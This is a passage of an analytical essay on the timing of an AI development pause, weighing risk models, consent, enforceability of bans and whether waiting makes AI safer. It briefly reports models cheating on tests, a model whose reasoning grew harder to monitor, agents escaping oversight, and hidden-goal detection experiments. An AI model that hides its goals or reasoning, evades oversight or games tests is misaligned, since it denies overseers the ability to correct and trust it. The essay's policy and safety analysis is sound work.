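It also depends on Growiec and Prettner's assumption that life has zero value at the lowest consumption on which a person can survive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which would mean that someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. If people are already that far above the minimum, growth can add almost nothing to their lives, and hardly any risk is worth taking for it.

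Jones's formula errs in the other direction. With *γ* = 2, it gives no value to a life lived on less than a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Income per head in sub-Saharan Africa is about $2,000, and people there plainly value their lives. The right minimum must lie between these two assumptions. The table repeats Growiec and Prettner's calculation for 30% growth and 3% discounting with three different minimums.

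| Today's consumption compared with the minimum | *γ* = 1 | *γ* = 1.5 | *γ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 times | 79% | 25% | 8% |
| 100 times | 64% | 6% | 0.5% |
| 47,000 times | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |

In the middle row, a planner with a *γ* of 1.5 or 2 would still refuse the 10% risk that the median AI researcher reported in the latest AI Impacts survey. So the case for caution doesn't depend on the extreme assumption, although the "almost completely safe" standard does. But the planner is choosing only between levels of consumption. If AI also cured diseases or slowed ageing, the acceptable risk could be much higher, as it is in Jones's model.

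Caring more about the future makes this planner more willing to gamble. With *γ* = 1, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the acceptable risk from 45% to 88%. In *Astronomical Waste*, caring about the future is a reason to put safety first, because Bostrom assumes people can still reach the great future later, whereas this planner must take the risk now or accept slow growth forever. Bostrom's reasoning therefore applies if the benefits of AI will still be available after a pause.

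A high discount rate can lead the planner to give little weight to later generations. With a 3% discount rate and *γ* = 1, the planner would accept certain extinction about 42 years after an AI takeover in return for 30% growth until then. Anyone who thinks that people 50 years from now matter as much as people today should reject that trade and be wary of the other results that rely on the same rate.

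Growiec and Prettner also doubt that the risks people take with their own lives show how much risk humanity should take. If one person dies taking a risk, others survive and can have children, but extinction leaves nobody. A society could sensibly let its members climb dangerous mountains and still refuse a much smaller chance of everyone dying at once.

Some people state the highest risk they would accept without deriving it from a mathematical model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called this limit his "Faust parameter" and put it at 2%, partly because he hopes AI will protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give a figure for his own limit, but says it is far below the present risk, which he thinks is at least 10%. He warns against applying such a limit to each new AI model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would be more likely than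 not to be extinct after 35 releases. A 2% limit makes sense only if it covers the whole attempt to build superintelligence, including every company that takes part.

### Who has agreed to the risk?

None of these calculations settles who has the right to take the gamble. Häggström imagines a family in a taxi that reaches a canal just as the bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family says no. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. Altman's product might do far more good than saving five minutes, but it might also endanger eight billion people, and Altman, unlike the driver, was not asking the people at risk for their consent.

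Bostrom's comparison with surgery has the same gap, because most of the world could not refuse a launch the way a patient can refuse an operation. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent and calls this "shockingly elitist". Bostrom might reply that he was asking what would be good for people, not who should decide, but a surgeon needs the patient's permission even when she knows the operation would help.

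The medical rule of consent is hard to extend to the whole world. If everyone had a veto, one person could stop any project that affected everybody, including most of the technology that made people richer. Without a veto, some people would face the risk against their will. Häggström concludes that the medical rule doesn't suit decisions of this size and asks for democratic consent instead. In 2025 he wanted elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. In his reply to Bostrom he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

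People who would die during a pause have not agreed to it either. If one healthy person could veto the launch of an advanced AI, a dying patient could ask for the right to veto the delay. Advocates of waiting can answer that a launch would expose people to a new danger, while a pause would leave them with the illnesses they already have. They can add that a patient who wants to take a risky drug has no right to make the neighbours take it too.

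That answer favours the people who object to a launch, but it doesn't resolve the patient's complaint. Governments that enforced a pause would stop others from developing a treatment the patient wanted. They would owe the patient a good reason, as they do when they refuse to license a medicine. Democratic consent gives both groups a say, though the dying are a minority and could easily lose the vote. A fair decision would have to consider how much the dying stood to lose, as well as their number.

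Nicholas Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that people constantly endanger others without asking. A driver might run someone over, and a person with flu might infect a friend. He concludes that imposing a risk cannot be wrong in itself, so the argument depends on the size of the risk. Häggström agrees that some risks, such as that of crossing the street, are too small to matter. But governments license drivers and set speed limits, so motorists do not decide entirely for themselves how much danger others must accept. Superintelligence could be far more dangerous than driving, which is a reason for more public control over it.

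A few company leaders now have most of the control. Häggström notes that Amodei put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25% in 2023, and Growiec and Prettner suspect that such leaders are unusually willing to take existential risks. Even if a leader's estimate is honest and the gamble would be worthwhile for that leader, it might not be worthwhile for someone with a different view of risk.

A worldwide vote might not produce the answer Häggström wants, however. Jones points out that poorer people have more to gain from growth and so may accept more risk. In his model with *γ* = 2 and 10% growth, an American with average consumption would refuse a yearly extinction risk above about 1.7%, while someone with half that consumption would accept up to 4%. Most people in the world are poorer than the average American, so a majority might vote to go ahead if they expected to share in the growth.

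Häggström believes that a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow the race to superintelligence. He cites press reports of opinion polls of Americans in 2023 and the British in 2025. Support for stricter rules is some evidence that people oppose a reckless launch, but it doesn't show how much risk they would accept or how long they would wait. He also guesses that most ordinary people, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in order to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd and would not name even 1%. They might answer differently if the question was about a treatment for their own child. A useful poll would have to describe both the danger of going ahead and the treatments that a pause would delay, and include people in poor countries and people who are seriously ill.

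## Whether a delay can be undone

Advocates of waiting say that humanity can make up for a delay but not for an existential catastrophe. Whether they are right depends on what people lose during the delay and on whether it ever ends.

### Late, too late and never

Suppose AI would have led to a cure for deafness in 2032, and a pause postpones it until 2042. Deaf people who are still alive in 2042 have to wait ten more years, but then they can hear. A deaf man who dies in 2038 never gets the cure. If the pause never ends and nobody finds the cure another way, no deaf person ever gets it.

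Humanity as a whole can recover from a delay. The woman can too, except for her ten lost years, but the man cannot. If the pause never ends, nobody can recover from it.

A permanent halt could itself be an existential catastrophe. In 2013 Bostrom listed "permanent stagnation" as one form of existential catastrophe, in which humanity survives but never develops the technology it could have had. If most of what humanity could achieve depends on superintelligence, a permanent halt would fit this definition even if everyone lived in comfort. In the post that predicted a long slump after a pause, wolajacy calls never developing superintelligence "a fate worse than even a moderate existential risk".

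That conclusion assumes that people could not achieve most of the same things without superintelligence, even over many centuries, and that the halt lasts forever. A 200-year ban would use up 0.00002% of a billion-year future, so on the impersonal view it would be a very small loss. But nobody alive today would see the end of it, so on the person-affecting view it would be as bad as a permanent ban. Two people who both fear a "permanent" halt may therefore have very different lengths of time in mind.

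Matthew Barnett, who wrote a long critique of an indefinite pause in 2023, doubts that a delay would leave the benefits unchanged, even if it could be undone. *Astronomical Waste* assumes that people who settled space a million years late would build a civilization as good as the one we might build soon. Barnett points out that a million years of cultural and biological change could alter what people value. If human values are so fragile that a small error in training an AI system could ruin the future, they might also be lost over a long wait. This is a good objection to a delay of a million years but a weak one to a delay of 20 years, since most of the people who made the decision would still be alive at the end.

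Extinction would also be a greater loss than a permanent halt. If nobody ever builds superintelligence, people miss its benefits but keep the world they have, whereas extinction takes away both. People living under a ban can repeal it, so the ban is irreversible only if something stops every later generation from doing so.

### How a short pause could become a long one

Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would use the law to delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. He described three ways this could happen. Governments could ban AI openly, as many have banned human cloning. They could announce a temporary pause and then extend it. Or they could leave AI legal but regulate it so heavily that nobody could build it, which he thinks is roughly what happened to nuclear power in the United States.

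Bostrom similarly warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good". One possible failure he lists is a brief moratorium that hardens into a ban. He adds that governments might keep extending a pause without ever formally making it permanent.

Barnett expects that a pause would normally be extended. If the law required companies to prove their systems safe, he doubts they could do so within decades, because a dangerous system might hide its intentions even under close examination. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, so companies could train much more powerful models as soon as it ended, and a government that foresaw this might be afraid to let them. The longer the pause, the bigger the expected jump and the stronger the reason to extend it again. Workers who feared for their jobs, among others, might also want the pause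 to continue.

Supporters of a pause reply that they always meant it to last until the world agreed either that AI was safe or that the remaining risk was worth taking, not for a fixed period. On this view, a government that extends a pause because alignment is still unsolved is acting correctly. An extension is a mistake only if the government refuses to go ahead once the evidence is good enough.

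Politicians might refuse to lift a pause, because public fear does not closely follow the evidence. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* describes how Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, became national news in September 2026 when he left Anthropic and warned that AI could destroy humanity. Several researchers had resigned with similar warnings since 2023 and attracted much less attention. The essay suggests possible reasons, including the attack on Hugging Face, but treats none as certain. If fear can grow this suddenly, it might also outlast the danger. It might also fade while the danger remains, and governments would then lift a pause too early.

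### What it would take to enforce a ban forever

A country that broke a worldwide ban could become extremely rich. Barnett compares this with tax havens, which survive even though most governments want to be rid of them, because a small country gains so much by undercutting others. He thinks the rewards from AI would be far larger, so a ban could not last more than a few decades without something close to a world government.

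Enforcement would also become harder every year. Using an estimate of the human brain's computing power, Barnett calculated in 2023 that training an AI system as capable as a person should eventually be possible for about $1 million at 2023 prices. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, so if an international ban made chips eleven times as expensive, ordinary hardware progress could cancel the increase in seven to ten years.

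Better methods could lower the cost even faster. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result in computer vision halved about every nine months. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $1 million after seven and a half years, even if chips did not improve. Researchers can make much of this progress with small experiments and a few new ideas. Governments would therefore have to police research as well as factories. Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban research into better AI algorithms.

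Barnett fears that this would end in a global police state. He quotes a scene Bostrom wrote about preventing the spread of cheap and extremely destructive technologies. In it, everyone must wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, whose cameras and microphones constantly send recordings to computers that look for suspicious behaviour, and officers can send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom's 2026 list of ways a pause could fail also includes a strong system of control that pushes the world towards totalitarian rule.

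Defenders of a pause point out that governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without watching everyone constantly. Large data centres are at least as easy to find. This argument is good for the next several years, while training the most capable models takes enormous buildings full of specialised chips, but it would be weak if a few people could do the same work on ordinary computers. The enforcement a pause needs therefore depends on how long it lasts. Inspectors might be enough for ten years, but a hundred-year pause would need something much more intrusive.

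This makes a permanent ban less likely than Barnett's estimate might suggest. If countries remain free and competitive, one of them will probably break the ban or persuade the others to lift it. A world police state might be able to prevent that, but it would be a worse disaster than the ban, because a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe whether or not it allowed AI.

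Barnett uses East Germany to show that bad government has lasting effects. Decades after reunification, people there are still more likely than West Germans to vote for socialist politicians. But East Germany is also an example of recovery, because its people got rid of an exceptionally thorough surveillance state after 40 years. A worldwide regime might last longer, as it would have no free neighbour and could use existing AI to read every message.

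Barnett agrees that a police state would be better than an AI catastrophe that was clearly about to happen. In 2023 he thought the evidence for such a catastrophe was too abstract, and he noted how well GPT-4 seemed to understand ordinary morality. The attack on Hugging Face has since provided more concrete evidence of danger, but it does not make a permanent police state any less bad.

### Whether the money would come back

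A pause might also be hard to reverse if nobody could afford to restart. In wolajacy's account, AI progress comes from Moore's law and investment. Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, works slowly and depends on the general progress of civilization. Investment speeds up AI more quickly, but it depends on debt, momentum and market sentiment. Wolajacy thinks the recent rise in AI's abilities looks exponential only because companies have spent so much more money. If a pause frightened investors away, only Moore's law would remain to drive progress.

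Even so, the fall in computing prices under Moore's law would eventually make up for the lost money. If companies could spend only a tenth as much after a pause as they do now, they could buy today's amount of computing power once its price had fallen by 90%, which would take seven to ten years at the historical rate. If spending fell by 99%, it would take 13 to 20 years. Many people would die during that delay, which is a serious loss for anyone who counts only people alive now. But the chance would disappear altogether only if chips also stopped improving or people lost interest for good.

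AI has already recovered from two collapses in funding, known as AI winters. One began in the 1970s and the other in the late 1980s, after companies and governments spent heavily on systems that did less than their makers promised. The second lasted many years, but researchers kept working on neural networks, and investment returned once these began to outperform other methods. A pause would start from a better position than either winter, because investors would be leaving products that already worked.

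wolajacy's evidence that investors are easily frightened is their reaction to the crisis around Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. He had resigned by 19 November 2026, when Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, reported that the company was looking for a successor. But Mowshowitz also reported that Anthropic was selling shares to the public for the first time that day, about two months after its chief executive had called for a slowdown. Investors might react far worse to a law that stopped all frontier training. So far, though, neither a scandal at the main supplier nor talk of slowing down has cut off the money.

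Katja Grace expects a restart for the more general reason that humanity will not forget a technology this valuable. Everyone would know that it was possible, and sick people, ambitious companies and rival governments would all have reasons to try again. Her argument is strong against the fear that AI would be lost, but weaker against the fear that people would keep enforcing a ban.

### Moratoria that ended and bans that did not

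Barnett divides past moratoria into those that ended quickly and those that turned into lasting bans. The table includes several of his examples and adds Japan, which also stopped using nuclear power after the Fukushima accident.

| What people stopped | Year | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Some experiments with recombinant DNA | 1974 | Scientists resumed under safety rules from 1975 |
| US funding for research that could make certain viruses more dangerous | 2014 | The government lifted the pause in 2017 |
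| Nuclear weapons tests | 1958 | The Soviet Union resumed in 1961, and a 1963 treaty banned all but underground tests |
| Older German nuclear reactors, for three months | 2011 | Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 |
| Japanese nuclear reactors | From 2011 | Japan began a lasting restart in 2015 |
| Cloning of human beings | From the 1990s | The bans remain |

Recombinant DNA is the most encouraging case. Biologists had learned to combine genes from different organisms and worried that they might create a dangerous germ. They voluntarily stopped some experiments, met at Asilomar in California in 1975, and agreed on laboratory precautions matched to the danger of each experiment. By 1982, bacteria with a human gene were producing insulin for people with diabetes. The biologists had a great advantage over AI researchers because they could contain a germ in a sealed laboratory and study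 it there. They also wanted to restart and largely controlled the decision.

The bans on cloning have lasted, but they are easy to keep because few people want to clone themselves and hardly anyone would die for lack of it. The restrictions on editing the genes of embryos are a closer comparison, since editing might prevent some inherited diseases. But even without editing, many parents can avoid passing on a disease by having doctors test embryos and choose a healthy one.

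Nuclear power is the hardest case for Grace. It was valuable and people knew how to build it, yet Germany gave it up. In the United States, capacity has been roughly flat since 1990, although new plants are legal. But people who gave up reactors could still get electricity from coal, gas and later the sun, whereas nobody has another source of the cures Amodei hopes for. France and China also kept their reactors running, so Germany or the United States could still buy the technology or relearn it.

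A worldwide AI ban would be more dangerous than the German ban because there would be no successful neighbour like France to show people what they were missing. It would also be harder to maintain, since any country that left would have all the benefits to itself. It is hard to judge which effect would be stronger from a handful of cases, none of which involved a technology as valuable or as dangerous as superintelligence might be.

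AI companies' own pauses have so far been short. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. In September it announced a broader pause on its most capable models and said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. By 19 November, Mowshowitz was reporting on two newly released OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, though parts of the September pause may still have been in effect. Anthropic's later delay of at least six weeks has no stated maximum.

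These cases suggest that a company with customers and rivals will restart as soon as it thinks it can. They provide little evidence about a pause that governments impose, because officials who lift a ban take the blame if something goes wrong and gain much less if all goes well.

### What would have to happen before a ban ended

The Statement on Superintelligence sets two conditions for lifting its proposed prohibition, scientific agreement on safety and public support, but gives no numerical threshold for either. It also isn't clear who would decide that scientists agreed. The AI Impacts surveys show that scientists are far from agreement now. But research could change their minds, so the prohibition could end without anyone having to abandon the reasons for it.

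Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, although they hope for superintelligence one day. A footnote in Bostrom's paper mentions their suggestion that a team of genetically engineered geniuses could help humanity through the transition. Even if the first of these geniuses were born in 2030, they would hardly be ready to lead the work before the 2050s, and well over a billion people would have died by then.

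Governments can amend a treaty that has no end date, so this one would not have to last forever. If nobody could agree on a change, the statement would let supporters of AI point to conditions they had met. An unlimited treaty with no such conditions would require them to persuade governments to give up a rule that was working as intended, and one powerful country might be able to block the change.

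A fixed end date, such as 2040 in the AI Futures Project's plan, makes an endless ban less likely but does not guarantee that researchers will have solved alignment by then. A possible compromise is a pause that expires every few years unless governments vote to renew it. People who wanted to continue the pause would have to make their case again each time. Renewal could become a habit, as Bostrom fears, but governments would at least have to look at the evidence before renewing.

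The conditions could also allow for nobody ever proving AI safe. Barnett is right that a demand for proof might never be met, and people do not demand proof from surgeons or aircraft makers. A rule that let companies proceed once the estimated risk was below, say, 1% would be easier to satisfy. It would also force governments to state how much risk they would accept, which most of the proposals avoid.

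### How likely "never" would have to be

The earlier example of option value assumed that people would be free to build AI once they learned it was safe. Building at once was worth 20 on average, and finding out first was worth 50.

Now suppose that the pause costs 5 whatever happens afterwards, and let *n* be the chance that it never ends, even if the news is good. Waiting is then worth

50(1 − *n*) − 5.

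This is more than 20 as long as *n* is below one half, so in this example people should wait even if there is a 40% chance that they will never be allowed to build. That chance is worth taking because AI in the example is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and if it is dangerous, they would not want to build it anyway.

The example put success at 100 and a catastrophe at −300. Other assumptions give different limits:

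| Value of a catastrophe | Research is right | Best choice today | Learning first | Highest acceptable *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −200 | Always | Build (40) | 50 | 10% |
| −300 | Always | Build (20) | 50 | 50% |
| −300 | 80% of the time | Build (20) | 34 | 26% |
| −500 | Always | Do not build (0) | 50 | 90% |

The limits are much lower if a pause makes AI only slightly safer and people learn nothing from it that could change their decision. In an earlier example, where waiting cut the risk from 10% to 8%, building now was worth 0.80 of the benefits and building later 0.84. If the pause has no other drawbacks, waiting is better only if 0.84(1 − *n*) is more than 0.80, so *n*, the chance of a permanent halt, must be below about 4.8%.

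The limit is lower still for someone who thinks that a future without superintelligence would be as bad as an existential catastrophe, because both would lose nearly everything that humanity could have had:

| Risk now and after waiting | Highest acceptable *n* if a catastrophe is no worse than never building | Highest acceptable *n* if a catastrophe is also as bad as success is good |
|---|---|---|
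| 10%, then 8% | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| 10%, then 1% | 9% | 18% |
| 20%, then 10% | 11% | 25% |
| 50%, then 40% | 17% | Anything below 100% |

The middle column is close to the view of people who care mainly about the very long future. For them, when the starting risk is low, removing one percentage point of risk justifies at most about a 1% chance that the pause never ends. *Astronomical Waste* supports a delay of ten million years to remove a single percentage point of risk, but not a pause that removes two points and has a 3% chance of lasting forever.

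Barnett's 10% to 50% is the chance that governments impose a ban that lasts more than ten extra years with no set end date. It is not an estimate of *n*, because it includes bans that end after 11 years and doesn't assume that a pause has already begun. If governments had a 50% chance of imposing some kind of pause, and a 25% chance of imposing one this long with no set end date, half of all pauses would turn out like that. Far fewer would last for millions of years, given how hard a ban is to enforce.

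People who count only those alive today have to use a higher figure for the chance that a delay can't be undone, because for them an 80-year ban is almost as bad as a permanent one. They might accept a 1% chance that humanity never builds superintelligence and still reject a pause that has a 20% chance of outlasting them. An end date would matter more to them than to someone who counts future generations, since it would protect them from a ban that is short for humanity but longer than their own lives.

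## Whether waiting makes AI safer

Supporters of waiting assume that the probability of catastrophe would fall during a pause. If it didn't, the pause would be wasted even if it ended on time. It is easy to calculate how fast the probability would have to fall to justify waiting, but much harder to find out how fast it would actually fall.

### How fast the risk must fall

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which counts only people alive today, the time to launch comes when the risk from AI has fallen to (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*). Here *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are a person's yearly chance of dying before and after a successful launch, and *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk from AI falls. Waiting is worthwhile only if today's risk, *p*<sub>0</sub>, is above that level. Solving for *r* gives the slowest progress that justifies any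 wait at all:

*r* > (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/*p*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>0</sub>.

Bostrom sets *m*<sub>0</sub> at 1/40 and *m*<sub>1</sub> at 1/1,400, a difference of 0.0243. If the risk is 10% today, *r* must be above 0.243 − 0.025 = 0.218. Over a year, that is a fall of 1 − *e*<sup>−0.218</sup>, or about 20%.

The answer is very different if only humanity's survival counts. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) gives the rule that waiting is then worthwhile if *r* is above *h*(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)/*p*<sub>0</sub>, where *h* is the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity. If *h* is 0.1% and the risk from AI, *p*<sub>0</sub>, is 10%, the threshold is 0.001 × 0.9/0.1 = 0.009, or 0.9% a year.

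The table shows how much the risk would have to fall each year to justify waiting. The third column uses the actual death rate of about 0.8% a year instead of Bostrom's 2.5%.

| Risk if built now | People alive today, Bostrom's death rate | People alive today, actual death rate | Humanity's survival only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 13% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 20% | 6% | 0.9% |
| 25% | 7% | 2% | 0.3% |
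| 50% | 2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

These are proportional falls, so a 20% fall takes a 10% risk to 8%. The rows differ much less in percentage points. With Bostrom's death rate, the risk has to fall by one to two points in the first year, whatever its starting level. With the actual death rate, it has to fall by a third to two thirds of a point. McAleese guessed that a year of alignment research removes about one point. If he is right, research is too slow to justify waiting under Bostrom's death rate but fast enough under the actual one.

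Nobody has measured this rate, because researchers cannot observe the chance that an unbuilt superintelligence would kill everyone. They can count how often a model cheats on a test, but a technique that halves the cheating might halve the chance of extinction or leave it unchanged. McAleese's one point is therefore a guess, and so is the 10% a year in many of the worked examples.

The table shows only when starting to wait is worthwhile. A pause of fixed length needs faster progress, because each year of research removes less risk than the one before. If the pause lasts five years and the risk starts at 10%, no amount of progress is enough with Bostrom's death rate, because almost 12% of people would die during the pause, while a launch today would kill 10% on average. With the actual death rate, the pause is better than launching now if the risk falls by about 8% a year.

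### Only one attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares expect alignment to take much longer than AI companies allow, because the methods have to work on the first system strong enough to overpower people. Researchers can practise on weaker systems, but if their methods fail on that first strong one, nobody will be left to correct them.

In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggests that researchers would have little time to practise on systems of roughly human ability. It cites the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating even the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest.

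Go has a clear score, though, and a program can play millions of games against itself. MIRI expects general systems to be better than people at some tasks and worse at others for a while. Researchers could learn a lot from them during that stage, depending on how long it lasts.

People as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares can justify waiting even if safety research progresses slowly. If the risk starts at 95%, it only has to fall by 0.06% a year, even with Bostrom's death rate. Above Bostrom's limit of 97%, waiting is better even if research doesn't reduce the risk at all. Their case for a long pause therefore depends much more on how dangerous they think AI is than on how quickly they expect research to help.

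Researchers could use today's models to test the claim that a first attempt at superintelligence must fail. This would be safer than launching a superintelligence. One team would train a hidden goal into a model, and another would try to find and remove it without being told what it is. If the second team usually succeeded at the first attempt, even as the models became more capable, the claim would be harder to believe. Repeated failure on today's models would suggest that researchers need much more time.

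### What researchers would study during a pause

Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the non-profit AI group EleutherAI, argued in 2023 that a pause would backfire. She thought that alignment researchers make progress by testing their ideas on capable models, and that a pause would leave them to work on theory or on increasingly outdated models.

Amodei also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, he thought models had become "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and that one or two extra years of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to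 pace AI development*, he would use the time for better testing, more reliable day-to-day operations, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

Amodei and Belrose agree that researchers need capable models to study. If he is right that researchers still have much to learn from existing models, her objection doesn't apply to a pause of a year or two. It would apply again once they had learned most of what they could from those models and needed slightly more capable ones. This is a reason to prefer a series of short pauses to one long one.

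Pausing too early could also make later pauses less likely. Bostrom warns that people might decide the first pause had been pointless and refuse another when it would do more good.

Amodei also expects the extra time to help because he thinks the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. In his November essay, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If that were true, waiting would achieve nothing. But extra care removes only the dangers that people know how to remove. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards deal with most of the problems of today's systems, but much more powerful systems may have problems that no current safeguard can fix.

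Some people think a pause helps only if the lessons from one model carry over to the next. Otherwise researchers could spend five years learning to align a system that companies will replace as soon as the pause ends. The lessons might also carry over in part. Suppose a year of research makes a system like today's 16% less dangerous, but only half of that improvement applies to its successor. Each year of research then makes the successor about 8% less dangerous, which is still enough to justify waiting, given a 10% starting risk and the actual death rate. If only a quarter applies, the reduction is 4% a year, which is too little.

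AI companies could test whether safety work carries over to later models, and they would not need a pause to do it. They could develop a safety method on one model, then apply it unchanged to the next and see how well it worked. If the method kept working over several generations, researchers would have a reason to expect their work to apply to later models. They still could not be sure it would apply to superintelligence, the step that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

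### The evidence from 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor, which suggests that safety methods do not always carry over to more capable models. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and people or other AI systems can read it for signs of cheating or deception. This check becomes less useful if a more capable model's written reasoning shows less of what it is going to do.

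Critics of waiting can cite this result to argue that years of learning to read older models' reasoning might be wasted on newer ones. Supporters can answer that a more capable model weakened the check, and that a pause would have kept the earlier models in use while researchers looked for a better check. Deciding between them requires knowing whether researchers can make Astra's reasoning readable again without making the model less capable. If they can do so within a few months, a short pause before each new model looks useful.

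AI agents also escaped human oversight several times in 2026, so researchers at least have real failures to study.

Researchers may also have more help from AI. In August, Anthropic published work on automated alignment research, in which AI systems do some of the work of human researchers. AI already speeds up other parts of Anthropic's business. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the nonprofit METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers believed that AI's help was much of the reason.

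If AI also doubled the speed of safety research, risk would fall by 19% a year instead of 10%. That is almost enough to justify waiting if the starting risk is 10%, even under Bostrom's death rate. This help from AI would be more valuable during a pause, because AI could keep speeding up safety research while work on more capable models stopped.

However, much of alignment is not well specified. Nobody can test whether a model is hiding a goal as simply as a programmer can measure whether code runs faster. A misaligned AI doing alignment research might also produce work that looks convincing but is wrong. Examiners could test how much AI helps by giving human and AI researchers alignment problems whose answers only the examiners know, and comparing how long each group takes to solve them correctly.

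Anthropic has partly described how it used its own delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company put off training its next model mainly to improve the model's alignment and secure its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, the company also moved more staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

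The company fixed 18,000 problems, so it had useful work to do, but that total doesn't measure how serious the problems were or how many remain. These security fixes may also stop a careless group from stealing a powerful model, but they don't change the model's goals. Neither report gives a comparable figure for alignment.

Outsiders cannot easily verify Anthropic's delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that nobody outside the company saw the original start date and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is finished. The blogger still believes Anthropic postponed something, because the company mentioned a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. METR, which began assessing Anthropic's safety practices after an agreement in October, could provide better evidence by running the same tests before and after a delay.

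Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to make future models more capable. It can use the model for safety research during that time, which gives safety work a small head start. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He now thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50, and he wants to stop the car.

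Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and the dangerous level of capability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. If research lowers the risk by 10% a year, that delay would reduce a 10% risk to about 9.8%. The waits of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would add up to 12 to 18 months and reduce the risk to about 9% or a little less. The delay could be shorter in both cases, because companies could keep using their older models to improve the next one.

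### Who would build it instead

Belrose also feared that a pause would move AI development to less careful developers. Rivals can overtake a company that stops, and work that stops in one country can continue in another. Researchers at the company that stopped might make great progress on alignment, but another developer could still launch a system that doesn't use their work.

Suppose a careful developer would otherwise be first, with a 10% risk of catastrophe. A pause would lower that to 8%, but it might let a careless developer launch first with a risk of 20%. If *d* is the chance that this happens, the overall risk after the pause is

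8% × (1 − *d*) + 20% × *d*.

This is below 10% only if *d* is less than one in six. If the pause made the careful developer's AI much safer, lowering its risk to 5%, *d* would only have to be below one in three. A modest gain in safety can therefore become a loss even if displacement is unlikely.

Amodei, quoted by WPXI, says that the American AI companies are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models is seldom more than six to 12 months. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use for alignment work when it matters most. In Bostrom's scenario of very fast safety research, the risk at first falls by 70% a year, so a three-month lead would reduce a 20% risk to about 15%, while a one-month lead would reduce it only to about 18%.

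Bostrom notes that a pause by the leading company has the advantages of needing no new regulator and ending by itself when a competitor catches up. A government can make all the companies in its country stop together, but it might exempt the armed forces. Bostrom worries that an exemption would move AI development into military projects with less public scrutiny, more interest in destructive uses and perhaps less competent work on alignment. An international agreement could prevent this shift if inspectors could verify compliance. Otherwise, development might continue in secret or in the countries least willing to cooperate.

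Such an agreement is some way off. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Washington and Beijing both rejected Amodei's first call for a slowdown. The two governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the hotline in his November essay, but it does not slow AI development.

Amodei would protect America's lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, guarding models against theft, and preventing unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, at least if it is judged by whether China would push the frontier much further by itself. If Chinese companies stay close by relying on American discoveries, an American pause would slow them too.

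A pause could help show whether waiting makes AI safer. If other developers caught up with the paused models and kept improving at the same speed, the pause would move the danger elsewhere. If they slowed down after catching up, the leader would have more time than its measured lead suggests. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is probably too short to show either.

### The build-up of unused hardware

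The chip improvements Barnett expects during a pause could also make AI more dangerous once the pause ended. Bostrom warns that if companies used all the new computing power at once, the sudden advance might be riskier than steady progress. AI researchers call such a build-up of unused computing power a hardware overhang.

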